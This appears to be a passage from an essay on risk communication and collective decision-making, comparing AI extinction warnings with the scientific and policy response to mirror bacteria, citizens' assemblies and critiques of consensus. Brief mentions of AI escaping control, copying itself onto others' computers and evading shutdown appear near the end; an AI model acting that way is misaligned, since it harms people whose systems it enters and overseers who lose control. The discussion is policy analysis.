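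Some campaigners instead object that warning of extinction is a poor way to rouse people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when messages describe closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so independent replication would be useful.

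Even if a message about present harms persuades more people, it may build support for the wrong measure. Someone who worries about losing a job may back retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop a dangerous AI from escaping control. A campaigner who wants limits on AI training to prevent extinction, but talks only about mental health, is hiding the main reason for the policy. Supporters may abandon the limits if someone offers an easier way to protect mental health. Campaigners can avoid this by describing present harms and the existential threat separately, and saying which of them each measure would reduce.

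### How a warning hardens as people repeat it

A careful statement can also lose its qualifications before it reaches the audience. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could end humanity. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this for the news site Semafor in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The opening sentence said leading figures backed a warning of "potential" extinction, but the headline omitted "potential".

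In the words Semafor quoted, Christiano spoke of a risk of losing control and did not mention extinction. An AI that nobody can control might kill everyone, but a person can consider loss of control much more likely than extinction. The headline described the original researcher's warning fairly enough, but it left readers with the impression that Christiano had endorsed a broader claim than the one he was quoted as making. A sceptic who compares the headline with the quotation may blame him for an exaggeration he didn't make.

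People can also easily turn "meaningful risk" into a stronger claim because it has no number attached. One reader may take it to mean 1% and another 30%. In 1976, the CDC warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu without giving a figure, and within two days the health secretary was warning of a million deaths. A speaker can guard against this by putting the probability, the outcome and any condition into one short sentence, so that a reporter who quotes it has to quote all three.

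## How to organise a decision among people who disagree

Even a carefully worded warning only carries information from experts to everyone else. In 1989 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, defined risk communication as an exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. On that view, officials have to listen as well as explain, because the people affected by a decision may know things that experts don't and may care about harms that nobody has measured.

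It is easy to explain a risk to people and neglect to listen to them. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, recommend that governments explain mirror bacteria openly and in accessible terms, choose analogies carefully, tailor messages to each audience, and prepare for objections and misunderstandings. A government could follow all of this advice without changing its plans in response to any objection.

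### Alternating between analysis and discussion

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council recommended a more demanding approach, an analytic-deliberative process that alternates between two activities. In analysis, specialists answer factual questions using methods such as measurement and modelling. In deliberation, specialists, officials and affected people discuss what they have learned, what matters to them and what they still need to know.

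Suppose a government is considering whether suppliers should have to screen everyone who orders mirror DNA. The process might go like this:

1. Officials, suppliers, chemists and patients' groups agree on what the government has to decide and by when.
2. They choose the options and the possible harms that analysts should examine, including any delay to drug research.
3. Analysts estimate what screening would cost and how many dangerous orders it would catch.
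4. The parties discuss the results and send the analysts back if an important question is still open.
5. Together they write a summary for the minister, including the disagreements they could not resolve.

The committee wanted sound science that also answered the questions the parties needed answered. American experts knew a great deal about influenza in 1976, yet the vaccination programme stalled when insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. If insurers had taken part in the first discussions, officials might have discovered the problem in March instead of the summer.

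The process takes time, and someone who opposes any action can keep asking for another study. It also does not specify who should take part in which discussion.

### Matching the discussion to the problem

In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), the risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn distinguish three problems that a hazard can pose and match each with a different kind of discussion. The last column of the table applies their scheme to mirror bacteria.

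| Problem | What it means | Who should discuss it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Causes and effects are hard to trace, but specialists can make progress | Experts from the relevant fields | Would immune systems detect a mirror bacterium? |
| Uncertainty | The evidence cannot settle how likely or how bad the harm is | Experts, officials and the groups that would bear the costs | How much useful chemistry should society give up for protection? |
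| Ambiguity | People interpret the same facts differently or hold different values | The wider public | May scientists take an irreversible risk on everyone's behalf? |

When the problem is uncertainty, experts cannot calculate the right amount of caution. Too much and too little both do harm, and to different groups. Klinke and Renn therefore want those groups to negotiate how much uncertainty they will accept in return for the benefits.

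The scheme saves effort, since a parliament need not debate how an immune cell recognises a microbe. But whoever sorts the questions has considerable power. The choice of which experiments to ban depends on how close each one comes to producing a living cell, so a chemist may regard it as technical. It also depends on how much risk the public will accept for the sake of new drugs, and chemists have no special authority to decide that.

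### How biologists changed their minds about mirror bacteria

Not long ago, many biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells whose reversed molecules might let them evade immune systems and predators. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass recalls that "everybody" thought the idea was cool (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The biologists hoped that mirror cells would produce new drugs and help explain the origin of life. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant to work towards them (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*), and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

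Chemists pointed out in the 1990s that a mirror organism might resist attack by normal life, but the technology then seemed too remote for anyone to study the danger seriously. By 2019 the technology was less remote, but Glass says chemists and biologists were largely unaware of each other's progress. No immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the Virginia meeting.

That same year, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological dangers, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman was troubled and asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, but none of them could reassure him.

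From late 2023, a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. Then he looked at the earlier steps that detect an invader and found that they depend on handedness. Glass said he started "feeling ill" as he went through the arguments, because much of his work over 20 years might be helping to cause a catastrophe. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the 2019 grant, was embarrassed that she had not seen the danger first.

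In December 2024, 38 scientists including these five published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. They write that most of them were sceptical at first, but that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, that funders not support research with that goal, and that governments consider monitoring sales of certain mirror-image materials. They did not ask for new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine.

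In the 2023 debate on AI, by contrast, eight weeks of argument barely changed either side's views. The AI disputants already knew each other's arguments, whereas each group of biologists had evidence that the others lacked. Exchanging views works best when people hold different evidence, as Aumann's example of two private coin tosses shows. The biologists' change of mind also deserves some weight because several of them were giving up work they had hoped to do. But it is weaker evidence than 38 independent judgements, since the signatories worked together and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

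### From a warning to a funding ban

The signatories then looked for wider support. In June 2025, scientists and ethicists met in Paris, where they concluded that mirror organisms should not be created and urged funders not to pay for such work, according to the Institut Pasteur, which hosted them. The institute organised the conference with a charity set up to address the risks of mirror life, so a sceptic might discount the result. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, a more independent body, examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, as Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*.

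In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of a self-replicating mirror organism "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, has said it will not finance research leading to a mirror microbe.

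The firmest measure so far came on 20 July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop privately funded work, and agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

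Scientists met again in Singapore at the end of September. According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by the meeting's co-hosts, there is still no binding global ban, and scientists disagree about how early in the work towards a mirror bacterium a ban should begin.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others oppose a broad moratorium on early research. Ellington told Ornes that, among possible harms to humanity, mirror organisms are "about position 382 on my list", although he wants the discussion to continue. Other critics note that certain sugars, even on pathogens, exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. David Bikard of the Institut Pasteur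 says present data indicate that a mirror bacterium could survive in our environment, but that the environment might prove toxic to it. The decisive test would be to make the organism, but that would create the danger the test was meant to assess.

The main practical dispute is about mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the cell component that builds proteins. Adamala would stop short of making them because she considers them too close to a self-replicating cell. Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce some medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. Hardly anyone now argues for making a mirror bacterium, as the break-even formula would predict, since banning the organism would sacrifice almost nothing. A ban on mirror ribosomes might prevent the development of useful drugs, so the old disagreement about the odds matters again.

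People also disagree about whether restrictions can wait for signs of progress. A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that reliable early signs are few and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The Singapore hosts would increase scrutiny as research combines more of the abilities needed to build a mirror organism. The two approaches are compatible if governments ban the organism now and use triggers to decide when to restrict the steps that lead to it.

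### What made agreement easier, and what AI lacks

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. The United States had already used the bomb when six powers resolved in January 1946 that the United Nations should deal with atomic energy, and many countries were reluctant to give up the chance of having one. No country has a mirror bacterium, and no industry depends on making one. Countries would also give up little by not making one, since mirror drugs don't require a living mirror cell.

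Scientists also had time, because they published their warning when the organism was probably at least a decade away. This allowed two years of meetings before anyone had to enforce a rule. That margin may be shrinking. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted, well-funded effort might create the organism sooner, and in 2026 researchers in Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not a mirror cell.

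Finally, specialists could check each step of the argument separately. An immunologist can test how the immune system responds to a mirror protein without anyone making a mirror organism. Hand changed his mind by examining one step in his own field.

AI lacks the first two advantages. Large companies already sell it, their investors expect it to become much more capable, and a pause would give up benefits that many people are counting on. Nobody knows how much time is left, and developers keep releasing new systems while the argument continues. Unlike biologists, who have no mirror bacterium to study, AI researchers can experiment on existing models. But they have no agreed account of how a much more capable system would escape control, so a specialist can't check each step as Hand did.

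The mirror case is therefore weak evidence that governments could agree to pause AI development, but it gives more reason to hope they could agree on narrower limits. For example, few companies would lose much from a ban on AI systems designed to copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission, and someone who doubts that AI threatens humanity could support the ban to prevent ordinary crime.

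### When members of the public deliberate

Klinke and Renn would leave disputes about values to the wider public, but most people have little time to study mirror chemistry or nuclear engineering. A citizens' assembly gives a small group that time. Organisers choose the members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members question experts, discuss what they hear and make recommendations. A deliberative poll also surveys such a group before and after it deliberates, to measure how opinions change.

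South Korea used this approach in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were almost 30% complete. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop them. A panel of 471 citizens studied the question for about a month and then met for three days.

| View | Opening survey | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop building them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
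| Undecided | 35.8% | – |

Both sides gained as undecided people chose, but the side that wanted to finish the reactors gained almost twice as much. In the same final survey, 53.2% said the country should rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The government followed both recommendations. It finished the reactors, although the president had promised not to, and planned to phase out nuclear power. The next president abandoned the phase-out in 2022.

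In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens chosen by lot worked out how to fairly cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He accepted all but three, but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. In February 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

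One likely reason for the difference is that the Korean panel answered one question with two possible answers, so anyone could see whether the government complied. A government that receives 149 proposals can adopt the easy ones and claim success. Two cases are too few to prove this, and the Korean decision was also easier to carry out because the reactors were already under construction.

Neither case involved a threat as speculative as mirror bacteria. Nuclear accidents and warming have both happened, so the citizens could study evidence of their effects. An assembly on mirror bacteria would depend far more on which experts the organisers invited, and its members could not judge whether Hand is right about the immune system. But they could address a question that immunologists can't settle through research, which is how much delay to new medicines people would accept to avoid a danger of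 uncertain size.

Scientists have done most of the deliberating about mirror life so far. The Institut Pasteur says they should not decide the matter alone, but its conference gave them private sessions to draft recommendations. The 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research had a similar weakness. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that technical questions dominated it and that it lacked discussion of the people the technology would affect.

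### The case against seeking consensus

Bringing more people into a decision doesn't help if the statement they agree on leaves out too much. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, criticised that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report's main projections were that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. They left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The report disclosed this, but a planner who looked only at the range could conclude that 59 centimetres was close to the worst case. Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that once governments accept the basic science, they need a full account of the uncertainty more than another consensus.

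This objection is particularly serious for existential threats. A group that publishes only what all its members accept will tend to leave out the extreme outcomes, which are the reason for considering a precaution at all.

In *Keep It Complex* (2010), the policy researcher Andy Stirling argues that when knowledge is uncertain, experts who give a single recommendation hide the assumptions behind it and help politicians avoid responsibility. He prefers "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts explain which option is best under each reasonable set of assumptions. On mirror ribosomes, they might advise a minister to ban them if she thinks the step from ribosome to living cell is short, and to allow them under supervision if she thinks it is long and highly values the drugs they could help make.

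Such advice is more honest than a forced compromise. A minister could still pick the assumptions that suit her, but she would have to do so in public. Experts can also make a joint decision and disclose who disagreed. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee, for example, sets one rate and publishes how each member voted.

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a chapter based on a 2021 paper, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to who takes part in the decision. They argue that a narrow group has defined existential risk for everyone. The field's most influential definitions count any permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and this potential involves vast numbers of future people, space settlement and beings more advanced than humans. By Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of people living sustainably and fairly without major technological progress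 would count as a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp point out that few people hold the values behind this definition. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some of those would want to maximise total well-being across all possible people. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are good, to use more varied methods, and to let democratic deliberation shape their recommendations.

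The history of the mirror bacteria warning partly supports them. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that the science began with mainstream public funding, while networks concerned with existential risk and the distant future have supported much of the later work on its dangers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early research and helps fund the charity that co-organised the Paris conference. That money may have helped biologists notice the danger much sooner, but it also gave a few donors unusual influence over which dangers biologists examined.

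The charge has limits. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view is not necessarily wrong. Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that someone who cares only about people alive today still has reason to prevent a disaster that could kill most of them. The source of Esvelt's funding does not affect whether an immune cell can detect a mirror bacterium. The charge is strongest when a recommendation depends on a contested idea of the good future, for example if a government cut hospital budgets to protect the chance of settling other planets.

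Defenders of consensus can also reply that a consensus report can include extremes. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Its members agreed on how uncertain they were, which is more useful to someone designing a sea wall than a narrow range that everyone accepts.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes something similar for AI. NeurIPS is the largest AI research conference, and over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani wants them to seek consensus on specific topics, using lessons from the IPCC, but does not expect them to agree on everything. IPCC authors reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. When they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms, describe the competing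 interpretations and record dissent.

After Bommasani wrote, the United Nations formed a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from around the world (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel weakens the claim that no suitable body exists. NeurIPS would include far more researchers, but many of them work for AI companies, which have an interest in the conclusions. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but that may be optimistic because the conference relies heavily on the industry's money.

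A more modest goal is for scientists to agree on what to measure and how to reduce their uncertainty. AI researchers whose estimates of the chance of extinction differ a hundredfold could still agree on a standard test of whether a model can evade shutdown, and publish the results in the same form. Biologists are already close to this kind of agreement. The scientists who signed the 2024 warning and some of their critics favour studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. The Institut Pasteur suggests another safe experiment, putting ordinary bacteria in a mirror-image environment. The bacteria would face the same difficulties there as mirror bacteria would in ours, so Glass and Ellington could each predict how well they would grow.
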